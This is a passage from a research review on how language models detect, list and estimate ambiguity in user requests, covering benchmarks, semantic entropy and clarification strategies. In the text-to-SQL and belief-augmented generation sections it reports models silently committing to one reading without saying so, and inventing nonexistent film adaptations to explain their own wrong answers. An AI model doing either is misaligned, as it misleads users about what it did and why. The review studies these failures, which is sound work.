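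The passages raised balanced accuracy by 2 to 9 points for nine of the ten models. Most of the gain came from clear questions, and several models got worse at spotting ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suspect that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable, so the model labels it clear without checking whether the passages support several readings. GPT-4o's results are consistent with this explanation, since it gained 26 points on clear questions and lost 18 on ambiguous ones. The explanation doesn't fit the results for GPT-4 or Claude Sonnet, which found more of the ambiguous questions with passages than without.

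Some of the false alarms may be annotation errors, because AmbigQA misses some readings and a model that finds one of them is marked wrong. But Su and Cardie also had the models judge 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each of which is supposed to have only one reading. A model that can detect an ambiguity should also detect when a rewrite removes it. Without passages, GPT-4.1 called 76% of the original questions ambiguous and 52% of the rewrites. The figures for Claude Haiku were 69% and 62%. With passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the rewrites more often than the originals (87% against 81%). Some rewrites still allow several answers, but it is unlikely that half of them do.

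The verdict also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on factual questions. With a plain question-answering prompt, Llama 2 7B found almost none of the ambiguous ones (F1 of 3%). With added instructions about ambiguity, its scores exactly matched those of a detector that flags everything. On a second set of questions, it flagged nearly everything even with the plain prompt. Qwen2.5 14B was steadier, and the added instructions raised its F1 on ambiguous questions from 4% to 45% without lowering its score on clear ones.

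Lee and colleagues got much better results on their whole benchmark when they gave Qwen2.5 14B a list of ambiguity types and had it reason step by step. With background passages included where available, F1 was 87% for ambiguous requests and 88% for clear ones. However, two thirds of the benchmark's ambiguous requests are visibly defective, like the fragment "where is the". On factual questions without passages, the same prompt did no better than the simpler instructions about ambiguity.

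The difficulty extends beyond English and beyond questions. In *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and wrote unambiguous versions of each. In one sentence, Xiao Ming admires the *dujuan* on a branch, a word that can mean either cuckoo or azalea. They asked eight open-weight models to say, yes or no, whether sentences were ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 had the best macro F1, at 63%, and the Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models scored between 36% and 55%. The larger reasoning models often called clear sentences ambiguous.

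A small classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on their own data scored 92%, but this may not mean that the distinction is easy to learn. They also gave the classifier each sentence's length and grammatical depth. Because people often make a sentence unambiguous by adding words, the classifier may have learned partly to recognise rewritten sentences. Retrieved examples of similar sentences also helped, raising DeepSeek-R1's score to 87%.

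A model that answers "yes" too often or too rarely might still give "yes" a higher probability for ambiguous requests than for clear ones. Researchers can check this by measuring that probability. Wu and colleagues did so for Qwen3-8B and found that the probability didn't reliably fall when they replaced an ambiguous sentence with a clear version. Chen and colleagues used the same probability as their direct-questioning baseline, which ranked written questions barely better than chance. On questions about pictures, its AUROC ranged from 0.36 for a small Qwen model to 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B. A better threshold for "yes" would therefore not have made most of these models good at detecting ambiguity.

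### "Knowing but not showing"

Su and Cardie also had the models answer the questions, and used GPT-5 nano to sort the responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions (a response could be more than one of these). The models nearly always answered. Given an ambiguous question without passages, the GPT models asked for clarification less than 1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 2.3% and Claude Haiku 4.9%. The highest rate in the experiment was 5.4%, for Claude Haiku on *clear* questions. Passages made clarifying questions rarer. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't signal it in their responses, which they call "knowing but not showing".

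The evidence for "not showing" is strong, although Su and Cardie had asked the models to answer directly. They also report a run with a setting called "refuse if ambiguous". If the models had refused mainly on ambiguous questions, accuracy should have dropped much further on those than on clear ones, since a refusal presumably counts as a wrong answer. Without passages, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by one point on ambiguous questions and not at all on clear ones, while Claude Haiku's fell by eight points on ambiguous questions and seven on clear ones.

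The claim that models know when a request is ambiguous is harder to defend. When GPT-4.1 is given only the question and labels it ambiguous, the probability that the annotators agree is 66%. The annotators considered 57.5% of all questions in the sample ambiguous, so the model's label adds little information. If only one request in ten were ambiguous, a request that the model labeled ambiguous would have about a 14% chance of being so, assuming the same error rates. An assistant that asked for clarification based on these labels would then mostly interrupt people whose requests were clear. GPT-4's labels were more informative, and 77% of the questions it labeled ambiguous were ambiguous, but it labeled very few that way.

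A model can also correctly call a request ambiguous for the wrong reason. Su and Cardie sorted models' explanations by type of ambiguity and compared them with human explanations. Nearly all the models attributed ambiguity too often to several people or things sharing a name, and too rarely to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer might be a continent, a front or a single battle. Wu and colleagues describe a model that correctly detected an ambiguity about who was crying, but then asked the user why the person was crying.

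The ten models showed some sensitivity to ambiguity, but their responses to users showed hardly any of it. They did so poorly on the yes-or-no test that it can't show how much ambiguity they detected but didn't mention.

### Listing the readings

A list of possible readings is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because an assistant can use it to ask a clarifying question or answer each reading. The list is also easier to check, since a model that names the wrong ambiguity gets no credit.

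Recent models are good at identifying types of ambiguity in a request when told how many to find. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which each business task contained three planted ambiguities and the model had to name exactly three types. Of the types named, 88% were right for GPT-5.1, 92% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But because the instructions fixed the number at three, the models didn't have to do the hardest part, which is deciding whether anything is ambiguous and when to stop looking.

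Wu and colleagues gave their eight models a more open task, which was to explain what each Chinese sentence could mean. DeepSeek-R1 gave 40% of the meanings that the annotators had listed, and the smallest Gemma 2 model gave 27%. No model ever produced exactly the annotators' set of meanings. Telling the models that the sentence was ambiguous changed the share of meanings they found by only −2 to +1 percentage points, so they can't have missed meanings only because they failed to suspect ambiguity. Tang and colleagues found that larger models bring up more of a question's valid readings.

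### Unable or silent?

A model that leaves out one reading of a request may be unable to handle that reading, or it may be able to handle it but not mention it. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) introduces a test to distinguish these cases in text-to-SQL models, which translate ordinary questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The paper tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

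In one of their examples, a user asks a film rental database for "the average rental price per day". Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2. Dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental length of four days gives $1.50. Both calculations fit the request, and someone who can't read SQL and sees only "$2" can't tell which one the model used.

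For each such choice, Xu and colleagues wrote three requests that differ in one phrase. Two explicitly ask for one calculation each, and the third leaves the choice open. They ran every query that a model returned and compared the result with a reference. If a model fails an explicit request, it can't do that calculation. If it gets both explicit requests right but gives only one calculation for the open request, it left out a calculation it can do. The prompt always invited the model to state any assumption the request didn't settle and to add queries for other interpretations, so the format didn't discourage it from pointing out the ambiguity.

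The results come from 204 sets of three requests, which two of the researchers checked by hand without seeing any model's answers. The models got 80 to 98% of the explicit requests right. Counting only the sets where the model could do both calculations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both for the open request 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. When a model left a calculation out, it could do that calculation on request 72 to 94% of the time.

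Xu and colleagues repeated the test on Ambrosia, the benchmark that contains the request for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget. The models could compute 49 to 66% of the readings they had left out, so inability explains much more of the omissions than it did in the earlier test. Even when a model could answer every clear version of a question, it returned all the readings of the ambiguous version only 12 to 28% of the time.

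Xu and colleagues call these omissions failures to report. That may be too strong, because a model can do a calculation that someone has spelled out without having thought of it itself. Sometimes a model did notice that the choice was open and still gave only one query. This happened in 10 to 65% of the sets where the model mentioned the choice and could do both calculations. In other cases, the models may have missed the issue. For example, 22 sets depended on how to treat ties, such as whether a top ten should include a row that ties with the tenth, and no model returned both answers for more than one of them. Nothing in the wording of those requests draws attention to ties.

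Asking a model to list interpretations before answering recovers some of the readings it would otherwise miss. Xu and colleagues propose using one call to list the interpretations of a request and separate calls to answer each of them. On 111 open requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both calculations for 64 with an ordinary prompt and 78 with this method, and GPT-6 Sol did so for 47 and 62. On 90 ambiguous questions from Ambrosia, the method found every reading for only 32 questions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 37 with GPT-6 Sol, so even current models miss many readings when asked for them.

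Pushing a model harder to find every reading can make it less accurate on clear questions. Saparina and Lapata's earlier method, *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), prompts the model to list every distinct way to understand the question, including the less obvious ones. With that method, GPT-6 Sol found every reading for 54 of the 90 questions. But on clear questions, only 44% of its queries were right, compared with 67% for the method that first decides whether anything is open to interpretation.

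The four models wrongly flagged clear requests much less often than Su and Cardie's did. They mentioned the choice in 38 to 70% of the open requests, and wrongly called it open in at most one of 204 explicit ones. That is a balanced accuracy of roughly 69 to 85% if we treat it as a yes-or-no test. Part of the improvement is probably due to newer models, but the test is also easier. The explicit requests contain a phrase that settles the choice, such as "each transaction counted once", and the researchers didn't count it as a false alarm when a model raised some other choice. Still, this is better evidence of "knowing but not showing" than the AmbigQA experiment.

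Benchmarks may even discourage models from reporting a choice. BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark, accepts one answer per question. For "Who is the tallest superhero?" it accepts only one name, although two heroes tie. When Xu and colleagues accepted either answer to 79 BIRD questions with two valid interpretations, the models' accuracy rose from 25% to 57%.

Listing the alternatives could also save the user effort. In a simulated conversation, answering every listed interpretation took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question first. The simulated user always recognised the right interpretation at once, but real users may not.

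### Training a model to list readings

Because prompting misses so many readings, Saparina and Lapata trained a model to list them. Their model, a version of Qwen3 4B, first reasons about what the user might mean and then writes up to five readings, each with its answer. For the film request, it would write a reading and an SQL query for each way of applying the budget.

The training data contains the right answers to each question but no descriptions of the readings. This makes the data cheaper to collect, since different answers turn up whenever annotators understand a question differently. The model tries each question 16 times and reinforcement learning favours the attempts that earn more reward. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of right answers, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of answers the model lists, and $M^*$ the best one-to-one matching between them. The reward is

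$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\displaystyle\sum_{(p,a)\in M^*} \mathrm{sim}(p,a) & \text{if the question is ambiguous (recall)} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\displaystyle\sum_{(p,a)\in M^*} \mathrm{sim}(p,a) & \text{if it is clear (precision)} \end{cases}$$

For SQL, the similarity is 1 if two queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. For answers in ordinary language, it measures how many words two answers share.

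Suppose an ambiguous question has two right answers. A model earns 0.5 for listing one of them and 1 for listing both. It still earns 1 if it lists both and adds three wrong answers, because recall ignores extras. Wrong extras lower the score only on clear questions, where the right answer alone earns 1 and the right answer plus one wrong answer earns 0.5. Saparina and Lapata showed the model three ambiguous questions for every clear one.

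The table compares the trained model with two untrained ones that were given the same instructions. Abg-CoQA consists of questions asked about a passage during a conversation. "All found" is the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the list included every right answer.

| Test | Model | Ambiguous: recall | Ambiguous: precision | Ambiguous: all found | Clear: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
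| Abg-CoQA | Qwen3 4B, prompted | 62.3 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 40.6 |
| Abg-CoQA | Qwen3 235B, prompted | 63.1 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 42.1 |
| Abg-CoQA | Qwen3 4B, trained | 78.1 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 40.7 |
| Ambrosia | Qwen3 4B, prompted | 22.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Ambrosia | Qwen3 235B, prompted | 46.2 | 48.9 | 18.3 | 57.8 |
| Ambrosia | Qwen3 4B, trained | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 74.7 |

On Ambrosia, a 4B model trained on that benchmark found every reading for 74% of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-6 Sol did so for 60% with the most thorough method that Xu and colleagues tried. The two results come from different samples of questions, and the small model had seen in training what Ambrosia's annotators count as a reading. Some of the skill carried over to AmbiQT, a text-to-SQL benchmark that the model had not trained on. It found every reading for 49% of questions there, compared with 38% for the prompted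 235B model and 9% for a version of the 4B model trained to imitate correct outputs.

The trained model still has trouble with clear questions in conversation. Its precision on them was 40.7%, no better than before training. Its list included the right answer for 91% of them, which Saparina and Lapata take as a sign that it recognises when a question has a single intent. But precision is the relevant measure, because adding wrong answers to a list can't lower the 91% figure. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, listing too many plausible readings is better than silently committing to one. That is reasonable for an occasional dangerous request, but a user who asks clear questions all day would soon tire of the extra readings.

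Three annotators also checked 30 ambiguous examples from each dataset to see whether each stated reading explained the answer paired with it. About nine in ten did. Some of the failures didn't state an interpretation at all, such as the reading "The question is ambiguous" paired with the answer "Unknown".

### Counts and probabilities

A literature search found no study that directly tests whether a model gives the right number when asked how many readings a request has, though one may exist. The closest evidence is the length of the lists of readings that models write.

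Saparina and Lapata's figures allow a rough estimate of how many answers the trained model listed, because dividing the number of right answers on a list by its precision gives the list's length. On Ambrosia, the model listed about 2.4 answers for an ambiguous question and 1.2 for a clear one. The true averages are 2.3 and 1, so the list's length would be quite a good count of the right answers. On Abg-CoQA, it listed about 3.2 and 2.2, where the true averages are 2.2 and 1. The lists were longer for ambiguous questions, but both kinds of question got about one answer too many. These averages don't show how often the count was right for a particular question.

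A probability for each reading of a request would be the most useful estimate, since an assistant could use these probabilities to calculate entropy and judge how risky guessing would be. Two systems already rely on them. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prompts GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to state a probability for each candidate intent, such as each product feature a shopper might prefer. The system then simulates the user's possible replies to a question and has the model restate the probabilities after each one.

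In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a model propose several possible intents and rate in words how well each fits the conversation so far. They use these ratings to weight the intents. They considered using the probability the model assigns to each intent's text instead, but typos and length affect that probability even when the meaning stays the same.

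Both groups report that their systems make better decisions than simpler systems do, but this is only indirect evidence that the probabilities are accurate. In the example of the report for one of two Sams, the colleague is the intended recipient with probability 0.7. A model that estimated 0.55 or 0.9 would still pick the colleague if it had to guess, so a test that scored only the guess would not reveal the error.

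As with counts, the search found no direct test. Such a test would need to record what many users meant and check, for example, whether they meant the readings the model rated at 70% about 70% of the time. AmbigQA doesn't record what users meant.

An easier test would check whether the model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other. Before the model asks "Do you mean Sam from the office?", its current estimate should equal the average of the estimates it would give after each possible reply, weighted by how likely each reply is. Suppose it now assigns the colleague a probability of 0.7, rates "yes" and "no" as equally likely, and would restate the probability as 0.95 after "yes" and 0.65 after "no". Those two estimates average 0.8, which is inconsistent with the current 0.7. A system that restates its probabilities after each imagined reply could easily produce such inconsistencies,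 and would then misjudge the benefit of asking.

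## Estimating ambiguity from repeated answers

An ambiguity can also show up in a model's answers when nobody has asked the model about it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Georgia may sometimes answer Tbilisi and sometimes Atlanta. A *sampled estimate* measures ambiguity by how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. The best-known such estimate is semantic entropy, which predicts errors well on quiz questions.

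### From ten answers to one number

Computing semantic entropy takes four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question $K$ times, often ten, with enough randomness in its choice of words for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Divide the size of each group by $K$ to get a probability.
4. Compute the entropy of these probabilities.

Suppose seven of ten answers to the Georgia question name Atlanta and three name Tbilisi. The probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is

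$$H = 0.7\log_2\frac{1}{0.7} + 0.3\log_2\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

That is equivalent to about 1.8 equally likely answers. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded responses would count as ten different answers and give 3.32 bits, even if they all named Atlanta.

A small model usually groups the answers by judging whether one sentence entails another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses the standard rule, which puts two answers together if each entails the other. This rule groups "It's Atlanta" with "The capital is Atlanta", but it separates "It's in Rome" from "It's in Italy" because the first entails the second but not the reverse.

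The entropy can depend heavily on the rule used to group the answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A rule based on shared word pairs put all ten answers in one group, giving an entropy of zero, for 40% of the questions. A rule based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, did so for 79%.

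Ten is also a small sample. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time. Even with a true split of 70 to 30, the rarer answer can easily turn up from one to five times, so the entropy estimate can range from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

More samples would reduce this error, but they wouldn't make semantic entropy a good detector of ambiguity. Chen and colleagues found it hardly better than chance on questions from conversations, and it was also hardly better than chance on AmbigQA with the same three models. On one set of questions about pictures, its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.67 with Gemma 3 27B and two small vision models. More fundamentally, answers can vary when a question is clear and agree when it is ambiguous.

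### Different answers that do not conflict

Lee and colleagues compare ten answers to the Georgia question with ten answers to "Where is the Colosseum?" The Georgia answers split evenly between the two cities, which gives an entropy of one bit. The Colosseum answers are Rome (five), Italy (three) and Europe (two), which gives 1.49 bits. Entropy therefore ranks the clear Colosseum question as more ambiguous than the Georgia question, although all ten Colosseum answers are true.

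Open-ended requests can have even higher entropy. If a model asked to name a desert animal is equally likely to give any of 16 answers, the entropy is four bits. Goloburda and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicts errors less well when a clear question has several right answers. Averaged over five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, its score was 0.59 on clear questions with one right answer and 0.43 on those with several, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

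In Lee and colleagues' test for incompatible answers, a question counts as ambiguous only if at least two of its valid answers cannot both be correct under a single reading. Variety alone is not enough, so the questions about the Colosseum and about organizing a desk both count as clear.

To apply the definition to AmbigQA, the researchers merged answers that belong in one list (such as a film's several locations), that differ only in precision, or that describe different aspects of the same thing. This changed 206 of the 1,679 questions they kept from ambiguous to clear. Another 15 changed from clear to ambiguous. The rule about aspects is debatable. Under it, the band and its vocalist are compatible answers to "Who sings A Crazy Little Thing Called Love?", though someone filling in a crossword would need to know which was meant. Two of the researchers independently labeled 150 questions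 from their full benchmark, QuireQA, and agreed on 88%.

Their detector, ARCHIVE, checks for conflicts automatically. A small classifier first catches visibly broken requests such as "what is the". For the rest, ARCHIVE prompts a language model five times to list possible answers as short statements. It keeps up to ten distinct answers, repeating some if there are fewer than ten. An entailment model then compares every answer with every other and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. These probabilities fill a ten-by-ten grid. A trained classifier uses this grid and an embedding of the question to label the question ambiguous, clear with a limited set of answers, or open-ended.

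For the Georgia question, with five statements naming each city, 50 of the 90 ordered pairs should be contradictions. The Colosseum grid is mostly entailments and neutral pairs, and the desk grid is almost entirely neutral.

False answers also cause contradictions, but a single false answer conflicts with all the others and so fills one row and one column of the grid, while two real readings spread conflicts across it. Lee and colleagues therefore inserted false answers during training and penalized the classifier if its prediction changed. This should help with an isolated error. But a model that gives Louisville and Augusta similar probabilities of being Georgia's capital in 1800 may list both equally often, and the resulting grid would look just like the one for the ambiguous question. The classifier could then distinguish the two cases only by the question itself.

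The table compares the F1 scores, in percent, of ARCHIVE and other methods on factual questions without background passages. All the methods use Qwen2.5 14B. AmbigTriviaQA is a separate set of 1,000 quiz questions, half of which GPT-4o made ambiguous by removing details.

| Method | QuireQA: ambiguous | QuireQA: clear | AmbigTriviaQA: ambiguous | AmbigTriviaQA: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of listed answers | 49.7 | 2.4 | 66.8 | 6.8 |
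| Prompt that mentions ambiguity | 45.3 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 62.0 |
| Answer first, then judge the question | 34.5 | 72.4 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning with a list of ambiguity types | 45.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| ARCHIVE | 61.3 | 85.7 | 79.2 | 69.0 |

The entropy method flagged nearly every question, but this is little evidence about semantic entropy because the method prompted for all plausible responses and apparently counted different wordings as different answers. ARCHIVE also had an advantage over the prompting methods because it was trained on labeled questions from QuireQA. Its lead in macro F1 over the best other method shrinks from 16 points on QuireQA to 7 on AmbigTriviaQA.

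The grid may account for only a small part of ARCHIVE's accuracy. On the whole benchmark, with passages where available, ARCHIVE's F1 was 89% for ambiguous questions and 90% for clear ones. A version that used only the question's embedding, without the grid, scored 88% and 85%. Most of the ambiguous requests in that test are visibly broken and never reach the grid, so these overall scores could understate its benefit on the harder questions.

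### Answers that differ because the model is guessing

A model's wrong guesses raise the entropy of its answers just as different readings of the question do. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, give the example of the question of who sang "Climb Every Mountain" in the film of *The Sound of Music*. The model's answers included Rodgers and Hammerstein, who wrote the musical, and a rule that flagged high entropy classified the question as ambiguous.

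Shi and colleagues assume that wrong guesses mostly vary from one attempt to the next, while answers that fit a real reading of the request recur. They prompt a model ten times to list all plausible answers and count how often each one appears. They then compute entropy over all the answers, over those that appear more than once, and over those that appear more than twice. They compare each entropy with three thresholds and feed the nine yes-or-no results to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many small decision trees. Training it requires only six labeled examples, which they reshuffle into hundreds of different prompts to produce enough data.

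They tested the method with older models, up to Llama 2 70B, and supplied the relevant passages. For the 70B model, the accuracies were:

| Method | ASQA | PACIFIC (financial reports) | Abg-CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a yes-or-no judgement | 51% | 54% | 47% |
| Entropy above a threshold | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Random forest | 65% | 62% | 71% |

In their error analysis, the entropy threshold produced 32.1% false alarms and 7.0% misses, while the random forest produced 25.4% and 10.1%. Ignoring rare answers seems to remove some wrong guesses, but also a few real readings of the request.

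When a search system chose the passages, the method's accuracy on ASQA fell from 65% to 59%, barely above the roughly 57% that a detector would score by flagging every question as ambiguous. Shi and colleagues describe the decline as slight because F1 fell only from 74% to 72%, but flagging every question would have given an F1 of about 73%. Lee and colleagues tried a version of the method with Qwen2.5 14B on factual questions, using the right passages. Its F1 was 51% for both ambiguous and clear questions.

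The assumption that errors scatter fails when a model repeatedly gives the same few wrong answers. If it alternates between Louisville and Augusta, any filter that removes rare answers will keep both.

### When one reading hides the rest

If a model takes "Georgia" to mean the US state 95% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten samples will all name Atlanta, which gives an entropy of zero.

Goloburda and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's uncertainty scores were lower for questions missing a crucial detail than for complete questions it got wrong. When they mixed incomplete questions with complete ones, semantic entropy's average score for predicting bad answers fell from 0.59 to 0.44. They found a similar decline in a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only measures that don't require word probabilities, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

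Chen and colleagues examined the errors of their edit-based detector on questions about pictures, again with Gemma 3 27B. The detector missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions. In 154 of these, it was unclear which object the question referred to, and for 69 of those the model gave at most two different answers, even after the edits. The detector also flagged 46 clear questions. Of these, 22 asked the model to count something, so the answers probably varied because the model miscounted.

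Training may make hidden readings more common. Liu found that a version of Qwen3-14B without instruction and preference training gave ten answers that all had the same meaning on only 1% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 40% for trained models. Sampling more randomly did little to restore variety in the trained models' answers. This evidence is indirect because TruthfulQA doesn't test ambiguity, but training that makes a model's answers more uniform could easily suppress its less likely readings of a request too.

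A model can still answer the dominant reading of a question after the question has been clarified. Baan and colleagues gave six models AmbigQA's rewritten questions, each of which specifies one reading. Accuracy was 5 to 7 points higher when answers to the other readings also counted as correct. Baan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes default so strongly to the most salient reading that they ignore the added detail. Flaws in the rewrites could explain part of the gap.

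Several methods try to bring out the less likely readings. Shi and colleagues prompt for all plausible answers, which helps a model get past its first choice but also makes wrong answers more likely. *CLAIM* (2026) samples from several models and computes entropy over the combined groups of answers. This could help if the models' answers reflect different readings, but the answers may also differ on the facts. Having a language model rephrase the question can make the answers to ambiguous questions less varied. Chen and colleagues found this with the small vision model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the paraphrases gave an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.71 for their mechanical edits.

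### A model that reads its own answers

Entropy reduces ten answers to one number, which discards any hints about why they differ. Baan and colleagues' method, *belief-augmented generation*, keeps the answers. A model answers a question ten times, then receives all ten answers in a new prompt. The prompt includes instructions to answer if the ten agree, ask a clarifying question if they reflect different readings of the question, and abstain if they contradict each other because the model lacks knowledge.

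For example, Qwen3 14B's answers to "Who plays the queen on Game of Thrones?" included both Emilia Clarke and Lena Headey, who play different queens. The model asked which queen the user meant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, simulating the user, replied that it was Margaery Tyrell, whom the model hadn't suggested. The model then sampled ten new answers. Nine named Natalie Dormer, so it gave that answer. This second round of sampling lets a model abstain if it is still uncertain after the user's reply.

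Without special instructions, the six models clarified or abstained on only about 3% of questions. The table gives their accuracy in percent on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, scored against one randomly chosen reading. The last column gives the range across three prompt versions.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer to a clear rewrite | Choice of strategy, no samples | Choice of strategy, own answers |
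|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 41.5 | 41.7–44.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 45.3 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 54.9–55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 24.7 | 25.2 | 29.5 | 39.8–52.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 40.8–60.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 58.8–63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 68.4–69.8 |

With the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 points over direct answers. But the scoring leaves out questions on which a model abstains. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right when it answers them all. If it instead abstains on 30, including 4 it would have got right, its accuracy rises to 51% (36 of 70), even though it gives fewer right answers.

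Clarification can't account for most of the gain in the Qwen3 models. Qwen3 14B's accuracy was only 42.8% even when it received questions that were already clear, well below the 58.8 to 63.8% it reached when it read its own answers. Baan and colleagues' breakdown confirms that abstaining was the main cause. For Gemini, the strongest of the six models, the strategies contributed more evenly, but reading its own answers added only 1 to 2.4 points over the instructions alone.

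Qwen3 14B and Gemini mostly answered directly when their sampled answers varied little in meaning (low semantic entropy), and clarified or abstained more often as entropy rose. Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 behaved similarly, but the two OLMo 2 models did not. When the models chose a strategy without seeing their answers, their choices had no such link to entropy. Baan and colleagues conclude that the method makes a model's behavior more faithful to its own uncertainty. That is fair, but the prompt explicitly tells the model to answer when the samples agree, so the link partly shows that the model can follow this instruction.

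The choices also separated easy questions from hard ones. Averaged over the three prompts, Qwen3 14B's direct answers were right on 68.5% of the questions it chose to answer, 16.5% of those it chose to clarify and 12.2% of those on which it abstained. It could tell where it was likely to go wrong. It was much worse at telling whether the question was at fault, as the share of ambiguous questions among those each model chose to clarify makes clear:

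| Model | Choice without samples | Choice with own answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.5% | 55.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 53.8% | 56.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.0% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 63.9% |

Baan and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions in the dataset at 58.5%. Against that figure, four of the six models did worse when their own answers were used to choose which questions to clarify than they would have by choosing at random. However, the 58.5% seems to include 170 questions with conflicting annotations that the researchers removed. For OLMo 2 7B, the share was below 58.5% among the questions it clarified, among those it answered and among those it abstained on, which would be impossible if the overall share were 58.5%. Without the 170 questions, the overall share would be about 54.6%, and the models would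 beat random choice, but only by between half a point and nine points.

The four newer models were less selective about what to clarify when they saw their own answers. They may have asked for clarification more often, which tends to lower the share of requests that concern ambiguous questions. We would also expect this result if varied answers led them to ask about questions they couldn't answer.

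The simulated users' replies support the same conclusion. If the answers had varied mainly because the questions were ambiguous, a good clarification should have removed most of the entropy. Entropy fell by 54% for Gemini, but by only 14 to 20% for the Qwen3 and OLMo 2 models and 1.7% for OLMo 3. Some of the remaining entropy may come from poor clarifying questions, but much of it probably reflects gaps in the models' knowledge.

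Sometimes the models invented an ambiguity to explain their own errors. For instance, when the sampled answers named different actors for the same film character, a model might attribute them to different adaptations that didn't exist. A user asked to clarify such a request would have to choose between nonexistent options. One version of the prompt encouraged this by telling the model to find an interpretation that would lead to each group of answers. Models could nearly always find one, because any wrong answer can look right if paired with an imagined question that it fits. They therefore asked for clarification especially often with this prompt.

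Clarifying questions were generally useful when the sampled answers stated their assumptions, such as "in the US" or "in Canada". Short answers take less compute to produce and are easier to group, but they often leave out these details, which would distinguish a second reading of the request from a mistake. For example, OLMo 2 13B's full answer about the release of a Harry Potter film gave the date "in the United States", while its one-sentence answer gave only the date.

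## Readings a request has and readings a model knows

Someone who asks "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" may mean Disney's 1967 animated film, where the answer is Sterling Holloway, or the 2016 remake, where it is Scarlett Johansson. A model that has learned only the 2016 cast will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, so its answers will have an entropy of zero. Asking which film the user means would help little, because the model couldn't answer for the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish *world ambiguity*, which depends only on the question, from *model ambiguity*, which also depends on what the model has learned.

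### Two sets of answers

Let $p^*(y \mid x)$ be the true distribution of answers to a question $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$ a model's distribution. Tang and colleagues define one set with all the right answers and another with the right answers that the model can give:

$$\mathcal{W}(x) = \{y : p^*(y \mid x) > 0\} \qquad \mathcal{M}(x) = \{y \in \mathcal{W}(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0\}$$

World ambiguity is the number of answers in $\mathcal{W}$, and model ambiguity is the number in $\mathcal{M}$. A language model gives almost any text a nonzero probability, so "greater than zero" means "not negligible" in practice. Wrong guesses don't add to $\mathcal{M}$, however often the model makes them. For the question about the snake, $\mathcal{W}$ has two answers, while $\mathcal{M}$ may have two, one or none. The *model-known readings* are the readings that lead to the answers in $\mathcal{M}$.

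The model should abstain if $\mathcal{M}$ is empty, give the answer if it contains exactly one, and ask what the user meant if it contains two or more. This rule ignores how likely each reading is, so an assistant that knew both casts would have to ask even if 99% of users meant the 2016 film.

To find $\mathcal{M}$ in practice, Tang and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model to each human-written rewrite of a question. They counted an answer as known if at least nine of the ten matched the reference. This test doesn't quite match the definition, because a model may reliably name Holloway when a rewrite mentions the 1967 film, yet never name him in response to the original question. Holloway would still count as known, but an assistant that doesn't connect the original question to the 1967 film won't ask about it.

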